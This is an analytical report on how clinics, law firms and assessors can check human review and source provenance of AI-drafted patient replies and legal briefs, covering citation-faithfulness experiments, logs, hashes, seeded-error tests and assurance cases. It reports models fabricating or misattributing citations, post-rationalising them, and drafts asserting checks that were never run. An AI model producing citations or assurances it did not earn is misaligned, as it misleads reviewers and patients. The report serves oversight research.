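In a trial of 70 clinicians, Everett and colleagues compared seeing the AI's analysis first with answering first. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI usually gave good advice, so clinicians who deferred to it would tend to score well, which weakens this result as evidence against answering first. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial can't show which order better protects a patient when the advice is bad.

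*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes software that enforces this order for people assessing documents such as grant proposals. It shows the AI's assessment only after the reviewer has finished her own, then sets the two side by side with the supporting excerpts. The researchers demonstrated it on a research paper but did not test whether it improved anyone's judgement. The lawyer could do something similar without such software. Before opening the draft brief, she could list the precedents she expects it to cite, which would also give her a chance of noticing a missing one.

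### What about lawyers?

Nobody seems to have tested any of these displays with practising lawyers. Williams describes a study in which law professors compared AI answers about contract law with answers by other professors, and generally preferred the AI's. But they judged which answer was better for students, not whether it was correct or whether its sources helped them check it.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 law students in India. Those who had come across fabricated citations said they verified AI output more often. Bad experiences may have taught them to check, but students who check more will also find more fabrications. Either way, the survey relied on self-reports and did not measure how many errors students caught.

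The medical results probably apply best to briefs that cite a real ruling but misdescribe it. A link to a real case on the right subject could reassure a lawyer, just as a passage on the right disease reassured the physicians. A ruling often depends on several parts of the court's opinion, so the link should open the full opinion at the relevant page instead of showing only an excerpt.

### Which displays help reviewers check?

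A tool that links its claims to the patient's record has performed well in realistic work. Gao, Balu and colleagues, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, tested a Duke University tool that searches the record and links each claim to the original entry. Twenty clinical staff prepared summaries and similar documents for 200 cases, half with the tool and half with the record alone. The tool cut the typical time from 9.7 minutes to 6.0. Physicians who did not know how each document had been produced rated those made with the tool no worse for accuracy or relevance, and 0.84 points higher out of 10 for completeness. But the comparison group had no AI at all, so the benefit may have come from the search and drafting rather than the links.

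The wording of AI advice also affects people's decisions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system gave descriptive flags instead of recommendations, their decisions remained unbiased.

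For the ibuprofen reply, the best-supported design would place the exact source passage beside each claim, with the rest of the document one click away. It would also show relevant facts, such as "warfarin is on the medication list", and leave the nurse to decide what they mean for the draft. Extra citations and an AI-written argument that the reply is safe would mostly reassure her. A list of relevant facts missing from the draft, like the one in PaperTrail, could also alert her to omissions. The next experiment should measure whether such a list leads reviewers to catch more of them.

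## Why can outputs alone not show that the requirements are met?

Suppose the ibuprofen draft correctly tells the patient not to combine the drug with warfarin. A nurse might compare the draft with the medication list before sending it unchanged, or might read only the first line and send it. The patient receives the same words either way, so an assessor who has only the message cannot tell whether anyone reviewed it.

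The wording of a text need not reflect what people did before it took effect (human oversight) or where its contents came from (provenance). If a draft gives the usual adult dose of ibuprofen, the sentence would read the same whether the model took the dose from the clinic's guideline or from its training. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits more than one explanation.

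The text still gives some evidence of whether anyone reviewed it. A brief that cites a non-existent case, for example, suggests that nobody looked the case up. But a good text is much weaker evidence that someone did review it.

### How much does a finished text reveal?

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 60% chance that a nurse properly reviewed a certain reply. She reads the reply and finds nothing wrong. The tool is usually right, so 90% of replies that were not properly reviewed also look correct, compared with 95% of those that were. Out of 1,000 replies, nurses would have properly reviewed 600, of which 570 look correct. Of the other 400, 360 look correct. So nurses properly reviewed 570 of the 930 replies that look correct, or about 61%, and reading the reply has raised the assessor's estimate by about one percentage point.

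Now suppose she starts from the same 60% for a court brief and finds an invented citation. If 2% of reviewed briefs and 10% of unreviewed ones contain one, then among 1,000 briefs she would expect invented citations in 12 of the 600 reviewed and 40 of the 400 unreviewed. Only 12 of those 52 were properly reviewed, so her estimate falls to about 23%. It stays above zero because reviewers miss things and because a lawyer can correct one version and file another, as the lawyer in *JMOR* said he had.

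Both results follow from Bayes' rule:

odds of review after reading = odds before × (chance of such a text with review ÷ chance of such a text without review).

The odds before reading are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The clean reply multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. The invented citation multiplies them by 0.02 ÷ 0.10, or 0.2.

All these percentages are invented, but the asymmetry holds whenever most unreviewed drafts look clean. If 90% of them do, a clean reply would raise the assessor's estimate only to 62.5%, even if reviewers caught every flaw. If the vendor improves the tool so that 99% look clean, a clean reply can raise the estimate to at most 60.2%. Clean text therefore becomes weaker evidence of review as tools improve. With a poor tool, whose unreviewed drafts look clean only half the time, a clean reply would raise the estimate to 74%.

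Reading more replies helps only if the assessor knows how often the tool's unreviewed drafts look clean. Suppose the clinic reviews either all its replies or none, and errors occur independently. Twenty clean replies would then raise her estimate of the probability that the clinic reviews them from 60% to about 82%. But if unreviewed drafts look clean 95% of the time instead of 90%, the same 20 replies are no evidence of review, because reviewed replies look clean equally often. To find out which figure is right, she would need the tool's original drafts, which the sent messages do not include.

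"Clean" here also means only that the assessor noticed nothing wrong. A reply that omits the warfarin warning may look clean to her too.

### Did the model use the source it cites?

A citation can be correct without being faithful. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the source, the source supports the statement, and the source had a causal effect on the statement. Nobody can check the causal condition by comparing the statement with the source.

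Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then found a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalisation. The answer and the citation are identical in both cases.

A nurse checking one dose has little reason to care whether the tool wrote from the guideline or wrote from memory and attached a matching passage, but a hospital that plans to rely on the tool next year has more reason to care. If the guideline lowers the maximum dose of a painkiller, a tool that writes from the guideline will change its drafts. One that writes from memory may go on recommending the old dose, even though its citations could all have been correct before the change.

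Some tools write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards. Their citations cannot be faithful, because the documents played no part in the writing. The nurse would see the same links beside the same sentences if the tool had written from the documents. The hospital could learn about the design from the vendor, but not from the drafts.

For tools that read the documents first, researchers can test faithfulness by changing the documents and running the model again. Irrelevant changes should not move a faithful citation. Wallat and colleagues tried this on Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from supplied documents. They gave it questions and Wikipedia passages, then pasted a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", into another document that gave no supporting facts, and asked the question again.

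The original phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those answers, the model credited the phrase to the altered document 12% of the time when the document was random, 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else, and 57% when it was relevant but the first answer had not cited it. The paper's summary figure of "up to 57%" unfaithful citations is therefore the highest of three rates, all from one model.

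Almost two years later, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, adding a comparison the original lacked. They used a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and gave it five passages per question. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there.

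As a control, the researchers ran the model on the same passages without the pasted words, to see how often it would cite them anyway. This control is especially important for passages that the first answer had already cited for another sentence. Without the pasted words, the model cited these passages every time. With them, it did so in 79% to 90% of the reruns, if any citation of the passage counts. That high rate came from how the researchers had chosen the passages and isn't evidence of unfaithfulness.

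For relevant passages that the first answer had not cited, the comparison rate was zero, so the paste alone explains the result. Citations moved to the altered passage for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set drawn from other web pages. These figures are much lower than 57%, but they do not show that models have improved, because the model, passages and scoring all differed.

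Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding it mainly for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. R-Search did slightly worse, following the pasted words in 5.9% of cases on the web-based set, compared with 2.9% for the original. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more but could have missed a smaller one. The result makes sense, because an agent is still rewarded if it answers correctly but cites the wrong passage. However, Khan and Bhuyan gave every model fixed passages, so these agents might behave differently when they run their own searches.

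Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another way to read the test. A model told to answer only from the passages could be following instructions when it cites the cartoon passage, once that passage contains the words. The model may well have used the Ledger article before the researchers altered anything, in which case the first citation was faithful. The test therefore establishes that some citations follow matching words, but it doesn't quite prove that one in seven was unfaithful to begin with. The first answer was right and cited the right article, so the researchers could discover this pattern only by running the model again.

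### Real papers on the wrong subject

Asking a model to cite its sources can make a text look better supported without making it so. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) tested five models without search tools on 36 written cases involving rare nerve and muscle diseases that doctors easily confuse, such as myasthenia gravis and Lambert-Eaton syndrome. The researchers looked up every paper the models cited in PubMed, an index of biomedical research that gives each record a unique number.

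Four of the models first answered without any instruction to cite. Two gave no references that the researchers could look up, and GPT-4.1 gave two PubMed numbers, both for papers in unrelated fields. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 89 references by author and year, but none led to one identifiable paper. A search for one of them, "Wolfe et al., 2016", returned more than 600 results.

The researchers then told three models to cite a PubMed number for every clinical claim.

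| Model | Different numbers cited | Relevant paper | Paper in an unrelated field | No such paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 15.3% | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 11.8% | 79.8% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 163 | 10.4% | 82.8% | 6.7% |

PubMed contains tens of millions of records, so a made-up PubMed ID of the right length will usually belong to some paper. A doctor who checks only that the paper exists would accept more than 90% of these citations, most of them useless. Invented court cases are easier to detect because the parties' names have to match the volume and page, whereas with only a PubMed ID, someone has to open the record and read the title to find a mismatch.

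The researchers counted a paper as relevant if its record contained one of about 30 terms, such as "myasthenia", and did not check whether it supported the claim, so even 15.3% may be too high. But they would also have counted a useful paper with none of those terms as unrelated. The results apply only to models that cite from memory, because a tool that searches PubMed first can copy real numbers from the records it finds.

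Ahmed and colleagues built such a tool, HEG-TKG, and compared it with its rivals. HEG-TKG draws on a database of 6,316 medical relationships, each linked to published sources, and passes the relevant ones to GPT-4.1 with their PubMed numbers. All 203 numbers it cited belonged to papers in the right field. Three neurologists, who were not told which system had written each answer, rated its answers 0.67 to 1.65 points higher out of 5 for verifiability than those GPT-4.1 wrote without being given any sources. But all three co-wrote the paper, and the PubMed numbers in the text would have made the system easy to guess.

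The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 text passages from much the same sources, without the database. Its answers contained no PubMed numbers, so they conclude that traceability requires a structured database. The experiment does not support that conclusion, because the passages they supplied lacked citation details. They also told GPT-4.1 to preserve the numbers when it used the database, but with the passages they asked it only to name sources such as "GeneReviews" where possible. A fairer test would have put the PubMed number beside each passage.

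HEG-TKG's own citations also need checking. The researchers had GPT-4.1 compare 200 of its claims with the abstracts of the papers cited for them. The paper's headline figure of 99% agreement counts every claim that the abstract did not contradict. The abstracts directly supported 53% of the claims, neither supported nor contradicted 46%, and contradicted 1%. The full papers may support some of the 46%, but others were plain mistakes. For example, HEG-TKG cited a paper on an eye condition for the outlook in Guillain-Barré syndrome, a different disease, and labelled that citation "gold", its highest grade of evidence.

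### Can another AI judge the citations?

If people have no time to check citations, a clinic might use a second AI instead. But if that AI sees only the text and has not memorized the relevant PubMed record, it cannot confirm, for example, that a PubMed number belongs to a paper on myasthenia gravis. It can assess only how plausible the citation looks.

Ahmed and colleagues report that AI judges cannot detect fabricated citations without outside data. They had three inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku, rate the verifiability of 108 answers from 1 to 5. In a second round, each judge also received a report on which PubMed IDs in the answer were real and relevant.

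| Source of the answer | PubMed numbers in the answers | Average score from text alone | Average score with the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 from memory | Almost none | 4.34 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4.1 with text passages | None | 4.58 | 1.43 |
| HEG-TKG | About 30 per answer | 4.59 | 4.65 |

In the first round, the judges overrated answers that contained almost no citations, even though the scoring guide assigned a 1 to answers with no citations and a 5 to those with verifiable citations for most claims. A program that counted PubMed numbers would have separated the first two rows from the third without any outside data. The judges did not fail to detect false citations, because the hundreds of unrelated papers came from models that the researchers had told to cite, and the judges never saw those answers.

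The second round is also less informative than it looks. Ahmed and colleagues write that only the audit was new, but the judges also received a new instruction to give a low score if the audit found no PubMed numbers and a high score if most were real and relevant. Agreement among the judges rose from worse than chance to excellent, as one would expect when all three follow the same rule.

The experiment shows that these judges scored confident medical prose too highly for verifiability, even though readers could trace almost none of its claims to a source. Newer models may do better. The neurologists were also too generous, though less so. On average, they scored the answers written from memory between 2.4 and 3.0, on a scale where 1 means that the reader can trace no claims to a source and 3 means that the reader can trace about half.

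The broader point about judges without outside data remains plausible, because the text does not contain the information they need. The remedy is to let the judge look things up, as GPT-5 did by searching a legal database in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

### Signs of authority can be copied

A certificate or signature is supposed to give the reader information that the text cannot. In *Arbuckle v. Tanner*, a father representing himself in a Nova Scotia appeal against an order on parenting time and child support provided AI-generated transcripts with a real transcriber's details. He had not used that transcriber, and according to LIANS, which insures the province's lawyers, he admitted this only after the transcriber denied doing the work.

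Justice Robin Gogan dismissed the appeal on 12 August 2026. Mach (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant's appeal after he blames AI* that Gogan wrote that the case was "not about a rogue AI tool" and that the man had apologised only after he was caught. The man was at fault, but the case also shows that a certificate proves little by itself. A person willing to copy a certificate will attach one whether or not the transcriber did the work, so its presence barely changes the odds in the earlier calculation.

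Certificates are still useful because most people do not forge them and those who do risk losing their case. That risk deters forgery only if someone checks sources outside the document, as the opposing lawyers did here. As a solution, Schmitz (2026), in *Counsel should check that trial transcripts filed on appeal aren't AI-created fakes*, quotes a senior family lawyer's advice to read certified transcripts more closely and earlier in the appeal, rather than any new technology.

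A genuine professional's name does not prove careful review either. 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* reports that in Indiana, Judge Paul Felix found errors that looked AI-generated in an official transcript. A real court reporter had submitted it, and the judge gave a reminder that proofreading is part of the job. Unlike the Nova Scotia transcriber, who could say she had never worked on the false transcripts, the Indiana reporter was correctly named on the transcript.

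A model's own assurance is weaker than either. A draft reply might end with "checked against your current medications". The model writes those words the same way it writes the rest of the draft, and it can do so without having received the medication list. If separate software did compare the draft with the list, its record of the comparison is evidence, and the sentence in the draft adds nothing to it.

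### Would more structure solve the problem?

The objection that the text only needs to contain more is right about citation correctness. If every claim came with an exact quotation and an identifier, anyone could check the citations using the text and PubMed, without knowing how the model or the clinic worked. The claim funnel that Zhang and colleagues used depends on such a structure. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that looking up a PubMed number takes a reader under ten seconds, while tracking down an author and year takes two to five minutes.

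Structure helps much less with omissions. A compulsory field for "other medicines" would help reveal that warfarin had been left out, since an empty field is visible. But the form would not help with a danger that its designer had not thought of, and it would look complete if the model wrongly entered "none".

It does not establish faithfulness either. Only 37% of the claims in HEG-TKG's answers carry a PubMed number. Ahmed and colleagues still describe every claim as traceable, because the system stores all the evidence it gave the model for each answer. But the model could have ignored that evidence, and they instructed it to add its clinical expertise where the evidence was thin.

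Another of their experiments suggests that the model did ignore some of the evidence. They inserted 15 false medical statements into the material the system gave the model. The model kept to the correct answer in 12 cases, which they attribute to what it had learned in training. That is good for patients, but it means an answer can come from training while the stored evidence supports a different one. In two cases the model repeated the false statement, once advising against corticosteroids for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for which they are standard treatment. Ahmed and colleagues count all 15 errors as detectable because a clinician could trace them to a source, but they did not test whether any clinician would.

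Structure in the text cannot show that review took place either. A field reading "reviewed by" can hold a nurse's name whether or not she read the draft. A digital signature would be better, because it can tie a particular person to an exact version and is hard to forge. It would have made the false certificate in *Arbuckle* much harder to produce. But the hurried nurse can sign as easily as the careful one, so an assessor needs evidence from outside the message, such as logs and tests of the nurses' work, to tell them apart.

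### What would access to the model's internals add?

Looking inside the model might help with only one part of the problem, faithfulness. The pasting test assumes that adding irrelevant words leaves the rest of the model's process unchanged. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that checking this assumption would require examining the model's internal states as it writes. In the Berlin example, this might indicate whether the cited document influenced the word "Berlin" or the model would have produced it anyway.

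Researchers would still have to show that they are interpreting the model's internal states correctly, which is hard without a set of answers whose true origins are known. Sources can also influence an answer to different degrees. A model's training data and a guideline in its input could both state that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin, and both might contribute to the sentence it produces.

Most hospitals and law firms have no such access to commercial models. They can ask the vendor to run the simpler tests, which require only changing the documents and running the tool again. For the ibuprofen reply, the vendor could remove warfarin from a fictitious patient's medication list and see whether the warning disappears from the draft. If the warning stays and still cites the list, the citation is false. If it disappears, the list probably influenced the draft.

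Neither method shows what the nurse did. Even a complete account of how the model produced the warning would end when the draft appeared on her screen, before she decided whether to open the medication list.

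## What evidence can show that the requirements are met?

To find out whether a nurse checked the ibuprofen reply, an assessor needs evidence from the clinic. The clinic could supply a log of how it produced the reply, figures on how its nurses generally handle drafts, or the results of a test in which someone planted errors for them to find. A log may show that the nurse opened the medication list, but only a test can show how often she would notice that a draft ignored the list.

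### The process record

In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose MedLog, a standard process record with nine fields that software fills in each time a medical AI model runs. The table completes all nine with invented entries for the ibuprofen reply, supposing that the draft recommended the usual dose without mentioning warfarin and that the nurse corrected it.

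| Field | Entry for the ibuprofen reply |
|---|---|
| Header | Event 48213; draft requested at 09:14:02 |
| Model | Drafting tool 7.2, with the versions of the language model behind it and of the clinic's standing instructions |
| User | Inbox software, acting for nurse 0417 |
| Target | Patient 88-2031 |
| Inputs | The patient's message, her allergy list and her last two visit notes |
| Internal artifacts | The search of the chart and its results, which did not include the medication list |
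| Outputs | Draft A, hash 3f9a… |
| Outcomes | 09:21:10, nurse opens the medication list; 09:22:55, nurse approves reply B, hash c27e…; 09:22:56, software sends the text with hash c27e… |
| Feedback | "Missed the warfarin" |

This record shows that the omission occurred because the model never received the medication list. It is also good evidence of review, because the nurse opened the list and then removed the dangerous advice. If she had opened the list but sent the draft unchanged, the assessor would know only that the list was on her screen for up to 105 seconds.

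Hospitals and vendors can exchange such records more easily if they describe them in the same terms, and *PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, supplies a vocabulary. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as the draft. An *activity* happens over time and uses or produces entities, as drafting does. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent. Here, drafting used the patient's message and generated draft A, and reply B is a *revision* of draft A. The nurse is the agent associated with the review, and she acted on behalf of the clinic, which keeps some responsibility for the result. The clinic can also attach a *plan*, such as its written checklist for messages about medicines, so that an assessor can compare what the nurse was supposed to do with what she did.

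Under the standard, using an earlier entity to make a new one does not by itself establish *derivation*, which requires that the earlier entity influenced the new one. For example, a painting does not derive from a colour that the painter mixed but never applied to the canvas. Similarly, a log can show that the model received a guideline, but not that the guideline affected the draft. If the log shows that the model never received a source it cites, however, the citation is unfaithful.

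The strings beginning 3f9a and c27e in the table are hashes. A hash function turns a text into a short string of characters, and changing even a comma produces a different string. When the nurse approves reply B, the software stores the reply's hash beside her identity. Just before sending, it calculates the hash of the outgoing text and stops if the two differ. If the lawyer in *JMOR* really had approved a corrected brief, this check would have blocked the uncorrected one. A lawyer using this check has to approve the exact file she will submit, because converting a document to PDF changes the hash even when every word stays the same.

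A matching hash is evidence that nobody altered the text between approval and dispatch, but not that the nurse read it. Anyone who can rewrite the log could replace both a text and its hash, so the clinic has to control who can edit stored records.

Logs can also reveal faults that nobody at the bedside would notice. In Bern, Switzerland, MedLog recorded the output of a model that warns intensive-care staff of organ failure. The average risk score fell from 0.18 when a patient's last laboratory result was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Noori and colleagues conclude that the model was partly using a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. A low score that reflected old data could have falsely reassured staff. None of the four MedLog pilots involved drafted replies, but a reply based on an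 outdated medication list could similarly mislead a nurse.

### Time, edits and acceptance rates

Most health record systems already log enough to show how often clinicians use AI drafts and how long they take to reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyses these logs for 75 health professionals at a large New York City health system between October 2023 and August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. They replied to messages 6.76% faster with the tool, although they took slightly more steps in the inbox.

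Changes to the tool's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%, but this doesn't show that the drafts became safer, because clinicians also choose drafts for their style. Physicians in the study preferred shorter drafts, and support staff preferred more empathetic ones. The software also wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that received no response. A rate calculated over all drafts therefore can't exceed 20%, so a clinic comparing itself with another should check which drafts each rate includes. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* lists the effort of reviewing a constant stream of drafts as a possible reason for low use.

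A high acceptance rate is just as ambiguous. As Williams points out, it may come from a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. An assessor can sometimes separate the two by having a pharmacist check a sample of the original drafts. Let *a* be the share of drafts that nurses send unchanged and *e* the share that contain a serious error. The share of drafts that went out with a serious error is then at least

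*a* + *e* − 1.

Suppose nurses send 97% of drafts unchanged and the pharmacist finds serious errors in 8%. Nurses changed or discarded only three drafts in every 100, so at least five of the eight faulty ones reached patients. If the nurses had sent 90% unchanged, the formula would give a negative number, which would not show whether any faulty drafts reached patients, because the ten they changed could include all eight faulty ones or none. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI in software development, recommends comparing the same two quantities. An operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its output, even if the written procedure requires review.

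Edits and time spent are similarly hard to interpret. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real pilots edited nearly all drafts before sending them, and that researchers commonly measure edits by how much of the text changed. As in the PaperTrail experiment, that measure does not show whether anyone corrected an error. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, 122 physicians spent longer reading messages when they had drafts, took no less time to reply and wrote longer replies. They may have spent the extra reading time checking the drafts carefully, or they may just have had more to read.

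Logs of what the nurse opened are more useful. If she approved advice about a medicine without opening the medication list, and the list was not already on her screen, she almost certainly did not check the advice against it. If she did open the list, that is weaker evidence that she made the check.

### How to run a seeded-error test

A seeded-error test measures the catch rate directly. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, sets out steps that a clinic could adapt. A pharmacist would work out the right answer to a patient's question without looking at the draft, keep a verified correct reply, and make a copy with one known error. The clinic would then give the faulty version to a nurse and record what she could consult and how long she took.

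The protocol also compares neutral instructions with explicit instructions to look for errors, which could help explain why nurses miss a problem. If they miss the absent warfarin warning under neutral instructions but find it when told that something is wrong, they probably know enough but are not checking. If they miss it both times, they may need training in drug interactions. The protocol comes from a case in organic chemistry and, according to the paper, would need validation with clinical cases and clinicians to be used for patient care.

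Suppose the clinic plants 60 serious medication errors and the nurses catch them all. They could still have been lucky. If they really missed 5% of such errors, the chance of catching 60 in a row would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or 4.6%. The clinic can therefore be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut for this calculation, the rule of three: when *n* trials produce no events, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is more than 30. The general formula for the limit is

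1 − α^(1/*n*),

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the same 60 catches would support a limit of only 7.4%.

If the nurses miss six of the 60, the observed miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4% to 20%. The clinic could be fairly good, or it could be letting through a fifth of its serious errors. To support the claim that nurses catch at least 95% of serious medication errors, a clinic needs 59 planted errors with no misses, 93 with one miss, or 124 with two. It should fix the number in advance, because if it keeps adding planted errors until the figures look good, it will overstate its confidence.

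These calculations assume that each error is a separate trial with the same chance of detection, which is rarely true of real staff and errors. If ten nurses split sixty errors, each sees only six, and a nurse who catches all six could still have a true miss rate of up to 39%. Testing nurses on sixty wrong doses also shows almost nothing about whether they notice omissions, so the clinic needs a separate set of drafts with missing warnings. It should also include correct drafts, because otherwise a nurse who discards everything would get a perfect score.

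### Realism and awareness of the test

Airports have tested screeners with planted threats for years. Software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags, and EU rules require screeners who miss too many to retrain. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found such problems in 65% of images where the threat was among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those where it was in a bag. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws could score well without getting any better at finding weapons.

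Planted text can also be easy to spot, for example if a pharmacist's added sentence sounds unlike the rest of the draft. A clinic could avoid this by using errors the tool itself has made. It could also run the tool without the medication list and keep the drafts that omit the warning, which would be entirely in the tool's own wording.

The test may also change the behaviour it measures. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In laboratory experiments reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among similar shapes when only 10% of displays contained one. Scattering 50 extra displays with known targets among the 250 real ones helped students find more of the real targets, with no significant rise in false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the extra displays worked by making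 targets seem more common.

Finding a letter is much simpler than noticing a missing warning, so the effect may not be the same size for drafts. An effect in the same direction is plausible, though, and would mean that a one-week test overestimates the catch rate in an ordinary week. A clinic could instead plant a few errors all year, so that it measures nurses under their ordinary conditions and they keep the benefit. It would have to vary the errors, because the students improved mainly at finding the kind of target that the extra displays contained. Planting only wrong doses might draw nurses' attention away from omissions.

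Tests can be informative even when participants know about them. UK staff who read breast-screening images must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, which provides sets of 60 cases twice a year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*). An earlier study compared the scores of 447 readers with three years of their real results (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019, *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*). Readers who detected many cancers in practice scored significantly higher than those who detected few and also raised many false alarms. This difference between groups does not mean that one score predicts one reader's work, but it is better support than any clinic has for a test of AI-drafted replies. Biro's study, the closest equivalent, used simulated messages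 and did not check how the physicians later handled real ones.

A planted error must never reach a patient. Fictitious patients are the safest method, though nurses may recognise the test from an unfamiliar name and a thin chart. For more realism, the clinic could plant the error in a draft reply to a real patient and have the software hold the reply after approval, reveal the error and restore the correct draft. The software should identify the test by its event number rather than by the planted draft's hash, because if a nurse moved a comma but missed the error, the hash would change and the software would fail to hold the reply. Urgent messages should be exempt, since the hold delays a real answer. A law firm could have a colleague plant an error in a draft and reveal it after the lawyer signs off, well before the filing deadline.

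### Building an assurance case

An assurance case pairs a claim about safety or compliance with such evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For example, the claim might be that nurses stop at least 95% of drafts with serious medication errors, and the evidence might be the result of a seeded-error test. The argument would then have to justify expecting nurses who caught 60 planted errors in March to catch real ones in November, when the vendor may have changed the model.

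The first step is to decide which claims the case needs. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* describes a method that starts from responsibility gaps, where the person who would be blamed lacks control or understanding. The analyst describes what the system does, the role of the person using it, and the gap between them, then writes a requirement to close the gap. For the patient reply, the software selects which parts of the chart to read, and the nurse is responsible for the result. The gap is that she may not know what the software left unread, so the requirement might be that every draft come with a list of the parts of the chart it used. In a user study, experts rated requirements written with this method higher than those from a standard method on six of seven measures of quality. Most participants were students, and nobody has validated the method on an industrial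 project.

In England, the NHS standards for manufacturers (DCB0129) and for the organisations that use their products (DCB0160) already require a form of assurance case. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, manufacturers show that they comply by producing a risk management plan, a clinical safety case report and a hazard log that tracks each hazard from detection to monitoring. For the patient reply, the log might list "draft omits an interaction with a blood thinner" as a hazard and nurse review as the control. A seeded-error test would be the natural evidence that the control works.

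The current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" them, a weaker duty than compliance. Legal changes in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind health bodies more strictly and to cover IT suppliers. In 11 focus groups in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers supported keeping the standards mandatory, but said that AI governance was a gap and that compliance checks were insufficient. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

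Courts have no equivalent, but a lawyer could write a short assurance case for her brief. Its main claim would be that the brief states the controlling law accurately and completely, and its argument would be that this follows if all five claims in the table are true.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| All nine cases exist | A database entry for each | The entry belongs to a case with a similar name |
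| Each case supports the sentence that cites it | The lawyer's note of the passage she relied on | She read the passage without the rest of the ruling |
| All nine are still good law | A report on later rulings, dated the day of filing | The service has not yet processed a recent decision |
| No controlling precedent is missing | Her own search, with the terms she used | Her search had the same blind spot as the draft |
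| The court received the version she checked | Matching hashes | She approved the file before finishing her checks |

The fourth claim is the weakest. The lawyer searched after reading the draft, so she probably searched for the issues it raised. If the draft overlooked a question of jurisdiction, she may have overlooked it too, and her search record would look just as thorough. A longer list of search terms on the same issues would not help.

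A colleague who has not seen the draft could search separately, and comparing the results with the lawyer's would give a rough estimate of how many authorities both missed. Suppose the lawyer finds ten relevant authorities and the colleague finds eight, six of them the same. The colleague found 60% of the lawyer's ten. If the colleague also found 60% of all the relevant authorities, there are about 13 in total (8 ÷ 0.6), of which the two have found 12. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. The estimate will usually be too low for precedents, because an obscure case is hard for both searchers to find. The check also takes a second lawyer's time, so a firm would probably reserve it for important filings.

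Software can check the structure of such a case. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* describes a design in which a language model drafts the argument and separate software accepts or rejects it by fixed rules. Every claim must link to evidence from an approved source or be labelled an assumption, which a person must approve. The argument must include all the required steps and contain no directly conflicting claims. Each AI-written part must have a record of the model version, the instructions, the retrieved documents and any human edits. The paper includes worked examples but no trial with users.

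These rules would stop the lawyer from leaving the fourth claim unsupported, but they would not expose its weakness, because her search record counts as evidence. Labelling the claim an assumption in the brief's assurance case would be more honest and would require a partner to decide whether to accept the risk.

### Choosing which outputs a person reviews

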